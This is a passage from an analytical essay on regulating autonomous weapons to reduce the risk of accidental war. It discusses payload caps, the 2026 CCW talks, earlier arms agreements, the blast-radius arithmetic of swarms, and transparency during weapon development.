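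The proposed solution is to settle these judgements in a forum that includes armed forces, civilians and humanitarian organisations. Blanchard and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to say who belongs to such a global community. India raised the same problem in the September talks when it reminded other states that their security conditions differ. Grading is more promising within a single government or alliance, where one authority can set the threshold. Rival states would each have an interest in rating their own weapons as low risk, and each would hold most of the evidence needed to dispute its own ratings.

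### Start with the worst weapons, or the easiest rules?

Zachary Kallenborn also wants the strictest rules for the riskiest weapons, but he would begin with swarms and autonomous weapons that carry chemical, biological or nuclear payloads. A swarm can make many mistakes at once, and no supervisor can follow every drone in a large swarm. Even one mistake with such a payload could kill a great many people.

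His priorities suit the problem of accidental war well, because many simultaneous attacks look deliberate and no government could calmly wait for an explanation after a nuclear strike. Rules on chemical and biological payloads would add the least, because treaties already ban those weapons for nearly all states. Rules on swarms would add more but would be harder to write, because forty drones are a swarm only if their software coordinates them, and an army can change that with an update.

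In *Beyond Deadlock*, the philosopher Maciej Zając (2022) proposes a package of measures that he thinks the great powers have little reason to resist. It would limit payload and size, ban autonomous weapons in the hands of non-state groups, and place moratoria on targeting people, on learning during combat, and on automating the work of mid-level and senior officers. He prefers renewable moratoria to permanent bans because nobody knows whether software will eventually be able to obey the laws of war.

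Some of these measures would help prevent accidental war. Stopping weapons from learning during combat would keep them closer to their tested versions, though Zając admits that violations would be hard to detect. Reserving senior officers' work for humans would preserve people's chance to stop an exchange before it spread. A moratorium on targeting people would do less, because it would still allow attacks on crewed warships and aircraft.

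Zając thinks it is immoral to delay these measures until there is a wider ban. In his view, an unregulated arms race would cause suffering "orders of magnitude greater" than restricted attacks on military equipment would. He gives no estimate for this comparison, but his argument needs only the weaker claim that partial rules are better than none and do not prevent stricter ones later. He also predicted that the rules would be easy to agree on, but CCW states have not yet adopted any of them as binding law, and the strongest opposition has come from the military powers he expected to find them acceptable.

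### Regional bans and no first use

Zając suggests banning autonomous weapons region by region if a worldwide ban is out of reach. Of the 40 states he looked at in 2022, all listed by campaigners as supporting new prohibitions, thirteen were in Latin America, a large majority of that region's states. Eleven were in Africa and only four in Europe. His model is the Treaty of Pelindaba, which has kept Africa free of nuclear weapons since 2009. Outside powers helped make that treaty work because they did not want nuclear weapons to spread, and he expects them to feel similarly about autonomous weapons. He concedes that autonomous weapons are much easier to obtain and hide than nuclear weapons, but he thinks even a twenty-year ban would spare a region the early and least reliable models.

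Regional bans in Latin America or Africa would do little to prevent a major accidental war, because the forces most likely to start one with autonomous weapons meet around Taiwan, in Korea, on the border between India and Pakistan, and along Russia's borders with NATO. A regional ban could still prevent a smaller war between neighbours, and it would be easier to negotiate before either had bought many of the weapons.

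Zając's other fallback is a no-first-use policy, under which states may own autonomous weapons but promise to use them only after an enemy has done so. He proposes it for a future in which these weapons dominate the battlefield but still cannot comply with the laws of war. No country would then dare to give them up, yet using them would be wrong. The policy would avoid the risk of disarming alone, and it would not require expensive monitoring of what other countries owned.

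An accident, however, is a first use that nobody ordered. If a navy keeps its autonomous boats on patrol and promises that they will not fire first, a boat that misidentifies a target and fires still breaks the promise, and the victim may feel free to release its own weapons. The policy would reduce the risk of accidental war only if states kept the weapons switched off or away from rival forces in peacetime, which would bring *N* close to zero. Otherwise, it could make matters worse, because a single mistaken shot would permit unlimited use.

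### Would partial rules legitimise the rest?

Ban advocates usually reply to such proposals that partial rules legitimise whatever they leave out. When the United States proposed a voluntary code of conduct in 2021, Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021) made a version of this argument, warning that voluntary measures would enable widespread development and use of autonomous weapons.

Human Rights Watch's objection has some merit, because a manufacturer could advertise its weapon as compliant with an international code, and a government could cite the code whenever anyone criticised the weapon. But the objection was to voluntary measures, and it is weaker against binding ones. Stop Killer Robots and the ICRC would also allow some autonomous weapons under restrictions, so they accept partial rules if these are strict enough.

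The history of landmines also counts against the objection. In 1996 CCW states tightened their rules on mines but did not ban them. Governments that found the new rules too weak went outside the CCW and signed a complete ban on anti-personnel mines the next year. The partial rules did not make mines acceptable, and disappointment with them may have helped bring about the ban. Still, major military powers stayed out of that treaty, and one case cannot show that partial rules never reduce the pressure for stricter ones.

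### What states agreed in September 2026

A group of governmental experts from the CCW states met formally for thirty days between 2024 and 2026 to work on a list of "elements" for a possible agreement. The group adopted the non-binding list by consensus on the night of 4 September 2026. According to the group's Dutch chair, the text describes what an autonomous weapon is, confirms that international humanitarian law applies, requires control and human judgement, and covers risk reduction, responsibility and accountability.

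The definition is broad. The December 2025 draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), already described a combination of weapons and other components that "can identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. According to a United Nations transcript, before the group adopted the final version, the chair read out the group's understanding that the definition depends on what a weapon can do, whatever its designers intended. On this reading, a drone that can attack on its own counts even if its operators always approve its targets.

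The chair also addressed a case like the swarm sent after scattered tanks. A weapon falls outside the definition if people have chosen the specific group of targets, such as a particular formation. It counts as autonomous if they have chosen only a type of target and the weapon selects which individual objects to attack. That would seem to include a swarm that went on to search the area for any tank it could find.

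Several states disliked the late changes to the text. Austria said a few delegations had introduced last-minute changes, some of them fundamental. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) names Russia and the United States among those that insisted on weaker wording. The final version narrowed the legal scope from all international law to humanitarian law, and dropped references to ethics, predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Brazil said every earlier draft had referred to reliability, predictability and traceability. Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* adds that the United States wanted flexibility about how people exercise judgement.

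Delegations also disagreed about how much of the prohibitions remained in the text. France said the text contained clear prohibitions, Brazil said the prohibitions had become weaker, and Cuba said states had deleted them. Turkey joined the consensus only after stating that the text created no new obligations. It also stated for the record that nobody would have to share source code or training data.

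For accidental war, the omissions matter more than the quarrel over wording:

| Subject | What the September text contains |
|---|---|
| Payload | The chair's summary mentions no limit |
| Scale of effects | It must be possible to understand a weapon's anticipated effects, but the summary mentions no ceiling on them |
| Risk reduction during development | The chair describes measures for various stages of a weapon's life, but Human Rights Watch reports that states removed references to design and development |
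| Information exchange | The summary mentions none, and the United States proposed voluntary exchanges for later talks |
| Escalation between states | The summary mentions no measure |

The summary is shorter than the text, so it may omit a minor provision. The chair and Human Rights Watch could also both be right about development if the text includes precautions such as testing without mentioning development by name. France listed legal reviews of modified weapons and the technical requirements for tests among the subjects that still needed work. If states followed the text, they would have to understand how a weapon behaves before using it, which might lower *p* somewhat. By the chair's account, the text would not directly affect *q*.

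Narrowing the text's scope to humanitarian law is also a loss, because that law mainly concerns wars that have already started. A text that covered all international law could have dealt with armed patrols in peacetime, when most accidental wars would begin.

### The November conference

All 128 CCW states could attend the review conference that met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026 to decide what to do with the elements. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed starting negotiations on rules to prohibit or limit autonomous weapons, according to WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*. Russia held up the opening session by demanding that observers speak only at the end, but no other state supported it.

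About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Cyprus Mail's *Countries agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (2026). Other governments had taken positions in between. In September, India asked for more time to deliberate and warned against stigmatising new technology. China asked for a mandate that everyone could accept, without committing to a binding treaty. Singapore argued that a treaty would have little effect if the states with the most advanced weapons stayed out.

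The conference ended before dawn on 21 November with a compromise. States agreed to "elaborate" an instrument within two years, after some delegations objected to the word "negotiate". The expert group will also recommend whether the instrument should be legally binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the compromise a significant achievement and said a binding treaty was still possible. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate one, according to Anews, and Stop Killer Robots called the mandate watered down.

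The ICRC also pointed to an October vote in which 163 states supported a resolution in the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament. According to the ICRC, the resolution called on states to negotiate an instrument. More states backed it than the 100 or so that wanted binding rules soon, partly because the vote included countries outside the CCW and partly because a state can support negotiations without accepting a binding result. General Assembly resolutions on such matters are recommendations, so the vote put political pressure on the opponents but created no obligation.

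A majority can win a vote in the General Assembly, but the CCW decides by consensus, so any one state can block an agreement there. Some observers and former military officials therefore want states to prepare to negotiate elsewhere, as they did over landmines and cluster munitions. South Africa, which supports negotiations, warned in September that this would split the discussion and deepen divisions. A treaty made outside the CCW could protect civilians where its members fight, and it might make autonomous weapons less acceptable even to countries that had not signed. It would do much less to prevent an accidental war between the major powers if the United States and Russia stayed out, because their weapons would still encounter rival forces under rules each country had chosen for itself.

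## Limits on the payload an autonomous weapon may carry

Autonomous weapons will sometimes attack the wrong target whatever their designers do, so one proposal is to limit the damage each mistake can cause. In *Toward a Ban on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, published in Communications of the ACM, the ethicist Wendell Wallach treats risk as the probability of an event multiplied by its consequences. He points out that autonomy is a set of features an army can add to almost any weapon. The risk of a particular autonomous weapon therefore depends largely on the munition it carries. The same faulty software is far more dangerous with a nuclear warhead than with a machine gun, even if it errs equally often with both.

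### A cap on large payloads

Zając would begin by banning nuclear payloads, and any others with similar effects, on autonomous weapons. He wants all the nuclear powers to declare at once that they will not put nuclear payloads on autonomous weapons, and then to sign a binding treaty. He would also ban very powerful conventional payloads on these weapons, or at least place them under a long moratorium. He doesn't say how many kilograms of payload would make a weapon very powerful.

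His reason is that a cap lowers the maximum damage a weapon can do, and therefore the risk a commander takes by switching it to autonomous mode. A 5 kg warhead explodes with the same force whether the mistake came from a decoy, bad training data or a mistyped order, so a cap limits the damage even when regulators haven't anticipated the cause, as they would have to do to prevent the mistake.

Zając has a similar reason for his moratorium on automating the work of mid-level and senior officers. A machine that did a company commander's job would control the whole company's firepower, so a payload limit on each weapon would no longer keep the total firepower under the machine's control small.

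### A minimum size

Zając also proposes a ban or moratorium on autonomous weapons below a certain size. He leaves the exact size to people who know more about the technology. His concern is that smaller weapons are easier to smuggle. An autonomous weapon the size of a penknife might be able to kill only one person, but if it were mass-produced, nobody could contain it. He fears that such weapons would make surprise attacks on civilians and infrastructure easy and perhaps attractive.

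In *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2022) describes a quadcopter smaller than a tin of shoe polish that could kill a person at close range with three grams of explosive. An ordinary shipping container could hold a million of them. Unlike rifles, which each need a person to fire them, these weapons need no supervisors, so a very small group could release them all at once. Russell calls this scenario speculative, but he thinks it would lead to cheap weapons of mass destruction that could also select their victims, such as all the men in a city or all the members of an ethnic group.

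Russell also points out that a conflict fought with such weapons could grow from ten deaths to a thousand and then to a hundred thousand without crossing an obvious line. The first use of a nuclear weapon would cross a line that governments on both sides would recognise.

In late 2019 Russell joined a small meeting of supporters and opponents of autonomous weapons at the home of the physicist Max Tegmark. When the group seemed to be getting nowhere, it considered a compromise that would require every autonomous weapon to have a minimum weight and explosive payload. This would exclude small weapons for killing people but leave the major powers free to develop autonomous submarines, tanks and fighter aircraft. Russell considers the compromise better than nothing, but he objects that it would accept the principle that machines may decide whom to kill, that manufacturers would keep pressing for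 smaller weapons, and that a black market would probably emerge.

The upper limit protects against accidents, and the lower one mainly against deliberate mass killing. A treaty could include both and permit weapons with payloads in between. Under invented limits of 1 kg and 50 kg of explosive, some familiar weapons would be classified as follows. The first three payloads are from Russell.

| Weapon | Approximate payload | Result |
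|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical palm-sized quadcopter | 3 g | Too small |
| Kargu-2 drone | 1.4 kg | Permitted |
| Harpy 2 loitering munition | 23 kg | Permitted |
| Heavy cruise missile | 450 kg | Too large |

The permitted weapons are still dangerous. According to Russell, the Kargu-2 is only the size of a dinner plate, but its payload can kill people, destroy vehicles, and damage buildings.

### What should a cap measure?

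The simplest cap prohibits one type of warhead, such as nuclear warheads. In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), Scharre and Lamberth reviewed arms control attempts from antiquity to the present and found that simple rules with a clear line work better. Their model is "no gas", a rule that every soldier can understand. But a ban on nuclear warheads would still permit a ten-tonne conventional bomb.

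A limit on weight would cover that bomb, but it would have to specify whether the metal casing counts. It would also treat all explosives alike, although some release more energy per kilogram than others. A limit on yield, the energy released, would account for that difference by converting every explosive into an equivalent weight of TNT. A yield limit would be harder to apply, because a rival can weigh a warhead more easily than it can measure the energy inside.

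A cap on weight or yield ignores how far a malfunctioning weapon can travel. A drone with 20 kg of explosive and a range of 10 km can hit only what is near its launch site, while one with the same payload and a range of 1,000 km could reach another country's capital. A cap could therefore cover both payload and range, but an air force could evade it by replacing some of the fuel with explosive before a short mission, or some of the explosive with fuel before a long one.

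| What the cap limits | Invented example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Type of warhead | No nuclear warheads | No limit on conventional explosive |
| Weight | 50 kg of explosive per weapon | Ignores differences between explosives |
| Yield | The equivalent of 50 kg of TNT | Hard for a rival to measure |
| Range and payload | No more than 10 kg beyond 100 km | Users can exchange fuel for explosive |
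| Total under one controller | 500 kg per swarm | Users can relabel one swarm as ten |

The last form is meant for swarms, but its use of the word "controller" is a problem. An army could divide one swarm among ten operators, and all the drones would still share the same model and its blind spots. To prevent accidents, it would make more sense to count all the weapons in an area that could fail for the same reason, whoever controls them. That total would be harder to define in a treaty, though an army could work it out for its own weapons from its software records.

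States would also have to decide whether the cap should apply only to autonomous weapons. Scharre and Lamberth suggest that states could limit physical features such as size, endurance and payload, and ignore the software. States worried about autonomous swarms that kill people, for example, could prohibit all small armed drones, including those with human pilots. Several Cold War treaties took this approach by banning whole classes of missiles, because a ban on only the nuclear-armed ones would have been harder to verify. But armies would have to give up weapons that nobody objected to, and small piloted drones are now among the most heavily used weapons in Ukraine.

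### Numbers in earlier agreements

States have specified weights in arms agreements since 1868. According to lagen.nu's *St Petersburg Declaration relating to Explosive Projectiles, 1868*, the Russian military invented a bullet in 1863 that exploded on hitting something hard, mainly for blowing up ammunition wagons. A version from 1867 also exploded on hitting something soft, such as a person. Russia then invited other governments to a conference on whether to forbid such projectiles.

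In the resulting *Declaration Renouncing the Use, in Time of War, of Explosive Projectiles*, they promised not to use any explosive or incendiary projectile weighing less than 400 grams in wars among themselves. They reasoned that armies only need to disable enemy soldiers, and that exploding bullets make the wounded suffer more without any military purpose. The 400 grams refers to the whole projectile, not the explosive in it. Because this is a minimum weight, the declaration is a precedent for Russell's compromise rather than for a cap.

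The declaration's purpose has lasted better than its weight limit. Air forces later widely used explosive cannon shells weighing about 100 grams, and Russell says only that the ban holds "at least approximately". Scharre and Lamberth conclude from the broader history that early rules on a new technology work better when they address what a weapon is meant to do, because its technical details keep changing. A payload cap depends on such details, so it would need regular revision. It would also have to apply in peacetime, whereas the declaration covered only wars between its members and lapsed if an outsider joined.

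The *Convention on Cluster Munitions* (2008) bans weapons that scatter explosive submunitions weighing less than 20 kg each. Article 2.2(c) exempts a weapon if it contains fewer than ten submunitions and each one weighs more than 4 kg, can detect and engage a single target object, and has electronic self-destruction and self-deactivation mechanisms. The Cluster Munition Coalition's *What is a cluster bomb?* emphasises that a weapon must meet all of these conditions. The limits on number and weight therefore prevent a manufacturer from claiming the exemption for a shell filled with hundreds of light bomblets, even if each bomblet is precise.

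The exemption also favours a simple kind of autonomy. The German SMArt 155 artillery shell is legal partly because the two submunitions it releases each search the ground below for a vehicle. Negotiators wanted fewer duds and less scattering over civilian areas, and sensors help with both. On a disputed border, however, a sensor might find a rival's vehicle that nobody meant to attack. The limit of nine submunitions applies to each shell, and an artillery battery may fire any number of shells.

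The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), a voluntary arrangement among 35 states, is closer to a cap because it singles out large payloads. It restricts exports of missiles and drones that could deliver weapons of mass destruction. Its *Equipment, Software and Technology Annex* (2024) places systems that can carry a payload of at least 500 kg for at least 300 km in the most sensitive category. Under the guidelines, governments should start from a strong presumption against exporting anything in this category.

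The definitions in the annex would be useful for autonomous weapons. Payload means everything a drone carries that it does not need for flight, including sensors and decoys as well as the warhead. Range means the greatest one-way distance the drone could fly with full tanks, even if its data link would fail much sooner, and an autonomous weapon might well keep flying after its link failed. Under the annex, governments should also consider whether a buyer could trade range for payload. A drone that carries 400 kg for 600 km is below the threshold as sold, but the buyer might be able to reach the threshold by loading less fuel and carrying 500 kg for 300 km.

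Governments have kept these limits since the regime's early years but changed what they apply to. In 2020 the United States added speed as a third criterion. Drones over both limits but slower than 800 km/h would no longer face the presumption of denial, according to an FAQ from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the American agency that licenses some of these exports. In September 2025 the State Department went further, announcing that it would review drone exports much as it reviews exports of crewed fighter aircraft, which the MTCR does not cover. *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales* (Kuramitsu, 2025) cites a Reuters report that this could allow the sale of more than 100 MQ-9 drones to Saudi Arabia.

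New Paradigms Forum's *The New U.S. Policy on UAS Exports Under the MTCR*, a speech about the 2020 policy, argues that a benchmark from the 1980s had become less suitable as drones developed. A slow reconnaissance drone and a ballistic missile can both exceed the limits of 500 kg for payload and 300 km for range, although the missile is much harder to stop. Still, one government exempted a valuable class of weapons without changing either limit or asking the other members. The MTCR also restricts only exports, so it doesn't limit the weapons its members deploy themselves.

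### One missile or 150 drones

The radius within which an explosion causes a given level of blast damage grows with the cube root of the weight of explosive:

$$R = k\,W^{1/3}$$

*R* is the radius, *W* the weight, and *k* a constant that depends on the level of damage. The cube root appears because the energy spreads through a volume of air, and volume grows with the cube of the radius. The damaged area grows with the square of the radius, and therefore as $W^{2/3}$.

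A cap that reduced a warhead from 450 kg of explosive to 3 kg would cut the explosive weight by a factor of 150. The blast radius would shrink by a factor of about 5.3 (the cube root of 150), and the blast area by a factor of about 28 (the square of 5.3). This would greatly reduce the damage if one weapon hit the wrong place, though the reduction would be much smaller than the reduction in weight.

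A military might replace the missile with 150 drones that carry the same 450 kg between them. Suppose that the missile's warhead causes severe damage out to 40 metres:

| | One missile | One drone | 150 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explosive | 450 kg | 3 kg | 450 kg |
| Radius of severe damage | 40 m | 7.5 m | 7.5 m each |
| Area of severe damage | 5,030 m² | 178 m² | 26,700 m² |

If their blasts do not overlap, the drones damage about 5.3 times the area that the missile does. In general, dividing a fixed weight of explosive among *n* equal warheads multiplies the total area by the cube root of *n*:

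$$n\left(\frac{W}{n}\right)^{2/3} = n^{1/3}\,W^{2/3}$$

A per-weapon cap therefore fails against swarms unless a second rule limits the total. A total measured in kilograms would still allow too many small warheads, because about 28 of the drones, with 85 kg of explosive between them, cover as much ground as the missile does with 450 kg. A treaty could correct for this by adding up $W^{2/3}$ for each weapon instead of its explosive mass, *W*. Under a limit equal to one 450 kg missile, a navy could then send 28 drones rather than 150.

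A minimum payload also helps to prevent accidents by limiting the number of weapons. With a minimum of 1 kg, a force could divide 450 kg of explosive among at most 450 weapons, instead of 150,000 of Russell's quadcopters. A limit on total weight alone would be a poor defence against his container of a million quadcopters, which holds only three tonnes of explosive, about as much as seven heavy missiles.

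Replacing one missile with many drones can also make an accident more likely. If each weapon has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of attacking the wrong target, the chance that at least one of 150 drones does so is about 1.5 per cent, roughly 150 times the chance for a single missile. For the risk of war to stay the same, a mistaken attack by one drone would have to be about 150 times less likely to lead to war than one by the missile. If the drones share a flaw, the chance of a mistake may stay at 1 in 10,000, but all 150 could then attack wrong targets at once.

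Navies had a similar experience between the world wars. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the size of each battleship and each navy's total battleship tonnage. It limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns but set no limit on total cruiser tonnage. The naval powers then competed to build cruisers up to the maximum, and in 1930 Britain, the United States and Japan had to agree on totals for cruisers as well.

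A payload cap might account for only part of any increase in small drones, since militaries already want large numbers of them because they are cheap. According to Kallenborn's Brookings article, India wants a swarm of 1,000 drones that operate without human control, and the US Naval Postgraduate School has modelled swarms of up to a million. A cap would add one more reason to build them, and it would be unfair to credit it with making forces safer if the total went unregulated.

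### What the blast model leaves out

The cube-root rule describes a bare charge that explodes in the open air. Warheads have casings that break into fragments, which can kill people far outside the radius at which blast alone would. How far the fragments fly depends more on their weight and speed than on the cube root of the explosive's mass. The table therefore understates the danger to people in the open from one 3 kg warhead, and probably from the swarm as well.

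For buildings, the error is in the opposite direction. At the edge of its radius, a small explosion produces the same peak pressure as a large one does at the edge of its own, but the pressure lasts a shorter time, so a heavy wall that the large explosion would knock down may survive the small one. The 150 drones might break windows and kill people over a wide area without bringing down any large building that the missile would have destroyed.

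Warhead design can matter more than weight. A shaped charge concentrates the explosion into a narrow jet of metal, so a few kilograms can penetrate a tank that would survive a much larger blast nearby. Explosions also behave differently inside a room or underwater than in open air. The target may also contain explosives. A small drone could sink a warship by setting off the ammunition aboard, even if the drone's payload were within the limit.

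The calculation also assumes that the drones arrive and spread out. Defenders may shoot some of them down, and a swarm that attacks one ship with all its drones covers much less than 26,700 m². These uncertainties make 5.3 unreliable as a prediction, but the conclusion still holds that limiting each weapon does not limit the force as a whole.

### Small warheads and sensitive targets

A small weapon can still provoke a large response if it hits the wrong target. In June 1914 a gunman in Sarajevo used a pistol to kill Archduke Franz Ferdinand, the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne. Within six weeks most of the major European powers were at war. The killing was deliberate, and historians still argue about how far governments used it as a pretext, but a limit on the weapon's power would not have helped. Kallenborn gives a recent example of a precise weapon with no explosive payload. Israel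 reportedly used a machine gun with AI-assisted aiming to kill an Iranian nuclear scientist without hitting his wife, who was inches away.

Attacks with large warheads do not always provoke retaliation. In May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft fired two anti-ship missiles at the American frigate USS Stark in the Persian Gulf and killed 37 sailors. Iraq said the attack was a mistake. The United States accepted this and did not strike back, partly because it then regarded Iran as the greater problem.

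A 3 kg drone that disables a nuclear warning radar might be more dangerous than a 450 kg missile that lands in an empty desert. Wallach similarly expects even low-risk autonomous weapons to occasionally start or escalate a conflict.

For any given target, though, a smaller warhead should still make war less likely. India's stray BrahMos missile, which carried no warhead, is an extreme example. Suppose, with invented numbers, that nine in ten unintended engagements hit something minor and one in ten hits a crewed warship or a warning radar. With large warheads, the chance of war is 1 in 1,000 for the minor targets and 1 in 50 for the sensitive ones. A cap reduces these chances to 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100. The average chance that an unintended engagement leads to war, *q*, then falls from 0.0029 to about 0.0011, so the cap prevents about 60 per cent of the wars.

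Strikes on sensitive targets account for more than 90 per cent of the remaining wars. Lowering the cap further would prevent few of these wars if a few kilograms are enough to kill a sailor or blind a radar. Keeping autonomous weapons away from such targets in peacetime would help more, for example with software that confines them to an area or keeps them a minimum distance from a rival's warships. A cap could then limit the damage if that software failed.

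### Heavy weapons that states want to keep

Scharre and Lamberth find that a weapon's military value is the most important influence on whether states want to restrict it. Some heavy weapons with considerable autonomy are very valuable. A heavyweight torpedo such as the American Mark 48 carries roughly 300 kg of explosive because it has to break the hull of a large ship, and it homes in using its own sonar. The American LRASM anti-ship missile, with a warhead of about 450 kg, can pick out its target among other ships when jamming has cut it off from its operators. Whether these weapons count as autonomous depends on how precisely a person specified the target, but a strict cap would at least restrict how navies could use them, and with a 3 kg warhead they would be almost useless against a warship.

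Zając claims that a cap would be easy to agree on. He says that the debate is about automating decisions at the level of an infantryman or a fighter pilot, but a fighter pilot can drop a bomb of about 900 kg. Most armed forces would probably accept a cap above that because it would affect so few of their weapons, but it would do little to reduce *q*, since a mistake with a 900 kg bomb could easily kill a ship's crew. A cap of 20 or 50 kg would do much more for safety, but it would be harder to agree on because it would affect weapons that navies and air forces rely on.

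CSIS's *A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR*, on the Missile Technology Control Regime, argues that the United States should treat supplying chosen countries with its more capable and more lethal missiles and drones as part of the solution to today's security problems. A government that holds this view about exports is unlikely to accept a low payload limit for its own forces.

Negotiators could make a low cap easier to accept by applying it only when the weapon selects its own target. A navy could then keep its 450 kg missiles as long as a person chose which ship to attack. It could not send such a missile to search an area for targets on its own, the use that could do the most damage by mistake. But navies most want autonomous search when an enemy is jamming their communication links, and a rival might suspect that the missile's software still allowed it.

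Another compromise would be to apply the cap only in peacetime, when patrols are near rival forces and neither side has decided to fight. Navies would give up less, and the cap would still apply at a time when an accident could start a war. But commanders would want to load heavier warheads as soon as a crisis began, when the cap was most needed. The treaty would need to specify who could lift the cap and how much warning they had to give, so that loading the warheads did not look like preparation for an attack.

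### Nuclear weapons without a crew

The case for a cap is clearest for nuclear weapons, where one mistake could kill hundreds of thousands of people. Zając argues that none of the usual arguments for autonomous weapons apply to nuclear weapons, since governments keep these in order never to use them. He thinks nobody would gain from automating them and that even North Korea should be willing to accept a ban. Wallach also wants states to prohibit autonomous ballistic missiles and submarines that could launch nuclear warheads, a ban he treats as one nearly all governments could accept.

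Russia's Poseidon shows that agreement on payload limits may be harder to reach than expected. Poseidon is an uncrewed, nuclear-powered torpedo that can carry a nuclear warhead across an ocean to attack a coast. President Putin announced it in 2018, and in October 2025 he said that Russia had tested one with its reactor running. Russia has not published its yield, and the lower outside estimates are around two megatons. By the cube-root rule, a two-megaton explosion in the air has about 160 times the blast radius of 450 kg of explosive and damages about 27,000 times the area, not counting heat and radiation.

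Russia presents Poseidon as a way to retaliate even if American missile defences could stop its other weapons. Schelling's distinction between forces prone to accidents and forces prone to accidental war gives this argument some support, because a government that knows it can always retaliate has less reason to strike early. But Russia already has crewed submarines that could survive a surprise attack, so Poseidon adds little to its confidence that it could retaliate, while carrying a nuclear warhead a long way with nobody aboard.

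Poseidon may not be an autonomous weapon in the usual sense. People may well fix its target before launch, and the ICRC's definition excludes weapons that only navigate by themselves, so a ban on nuclear weapons that select their own targets might not cover it. It is dangerous because of the time between the decision to launch and the explosion. A journey of 10,000 km at 100 km/h takes about four days, and radio signals travel very poorly through seawater, so two governments might agree to a ceasefire on the second day and be unable to recall the warhead. Wallach describes a similar problem with a walking robot that carries explosives to a military outpost. The robot explodes even though the outpost has become a makeshift hospital by the time it arrives.

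A ban could prohibit nuclear warheads on any uncrewed vehicle that travels for more than, say, an hour without people being able to stop it. The time limit would exempt ordinary ballistic missiles, which nobody can recall either but which arrive in about half an hour. Wallach warns that rules for simple autonomous weapons soon apply to existing missiles too, and the nuclear powers would reject a ban that outlawed most of their arsenals.

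In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi took a step in the direction Zając proposes when they agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. That promise covers the order to launch but not the vehicle that carries the warhead, so a country that made it could still build its own Poseidon, as long as a person gave the order to send it.

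## Transparency while the weapons are being developed

A payload cap limits the damage a mistake can do, but it does not help the victim's government recognize the attack as a mistake. Transparency during development might help, if the disclosures come before the weapon operates near a rival's forces.

Different parties hold different parts of the information that a state could disclose. The manufacturer knows what data it used to train the software, the defence ministry knows the test results, and the commander knows where the weapon will patrol. They could inform their own parliament and auditors, allies, a rival government, or everyone. Informing the rival matters most for preventing accidental war, and a government can do this privately so that armed groups do not learn the same details. The advantage of a public statement is that journalists and engineers may notice if it is false.

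### One drone from design to fielding

A navy might want an armed drone to patrol a disputed strait. The drone would fly for ten hours at a time, look for fast attack boats, and carry two small missiles. A supervisor could stop an attack as long as the radio link worked.

Openness is easiest at the design stage. The rival will see the drones sooner or later, so the navy loses little by announcing that they can attack on their own, will look for boats, and will stay within the strait. Openness about training is riskier. The contractor tells the ministry which boats and weather conditions are rare in the training images, but the ministry does not pass the list on, because the rival could use it to disguise its boats.

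In 2,000 test trials, the drone wrongly selects five boats. In four of those cases, someone aboard had just fired a signal flare, which the software classified as a missile launch. Retraining reduces the problem but does not eliminate it. The navy tells the rival how it tested the drone and warns that flares can provoke an attack, but it keeps the exact colours, distances and angles secret. Since 2,000 trials cannot rule out rarer faults, the rival should not treat the known failures as a complete list.

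| Stage | What the navy tells the rival | What it keeps from the rival |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Degree of autonomy, type of target, patrol area | Range of the sensors |
| Training | Nothing | Sources of the images and the gaps in them |
| Testing | Methods, number of trials, the problem with flares | Exact conditions that cause the problem |
| Legal review and approval | That lawyers reviewed the drone, and the conditions they set | The legal advice |
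| Fielding | Start date, markings, a duty officer's telephone number | Routes and number of drones in the air |
| Software update | Date of the update, and whether the navy repeated the tests | The model itself |
| Near miss | Time, place and software version | Sensor recordings |

Updates and near misses happen after a drone is fielded, but they are part of development because a drone with a new recognition model is in effect a new weapon. If the navy updates the model without saying so, its earlier statement about flares may be wrong in either direction.

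### What a rival could do with the information

Governments that know little about a rival's weapons often assume the worst. Simmons-Edler and colleagues expect that policymakers who are unsure how well AI weapons work will overestimate them, because investing too little seems more dangerous than investing too much. In the late 1950s, many American officials feared that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of intercontinental missiles. By September 1961, American intelligence had used satellite photographs to estimate that the Soviets had at most 25 launchers, but the United States was already expanding its own missile force. Accurate information about autonomous weapons could make a rival less inclined to rush its own into service and less afraid that a swarm will destroy its forces in the first hour of a war.

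A rival could also use the information to avoid an accident. If its sailors know about the flares, they can signal by radio when a drone is near. This lowers *p*, the chance that a mission goes wrong, even if the developers never fix the fault.

After an attack, earlier disclosure would make a malfunction easier to recognise. In the earlier example of a crisis, an accidental strike had a chance of 1 in 50 and a deliberate one a chance of 1 in 20, so a victim with no other evidence would think a strike about 71 per cent likely to be deliberate. Suppose that the drone attacks a boat that has just fired a flare. Suppose also that four in five accidental strikes would follow this pattern, but only one in ten deliberate strikes would. The probability that the strike was deliberate is then

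$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.1}{0.05 \times 0.1 + 0.02 \times 0.8} \approx 24\%$$

The victim still cannot be certain, but it has a much better reason to wait. It would not have that reason if the navy mentioned the flares only afterwards, because a guilty government could invent a fault.

The rival also needs to know whom to call. When an Indian missile strayed into Pakistan in 2022, India reportedly did not use the existing military hotline. A phone number for the unit that operates the drones might be more useful than a line between senior headquarters, because the people who answer could immediately recall the other drones and say which software version the stray drone was running.

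### Reasons not to believe a disclosure

Just Security points out that policy alone keeps some weapons semi-autonomous. A government's accurate description of a weapon's autonomy may therefore be false a week later. A rival that plans for war will prepare for what the weapon can do and give little weight to the setting its owner has promised to use.

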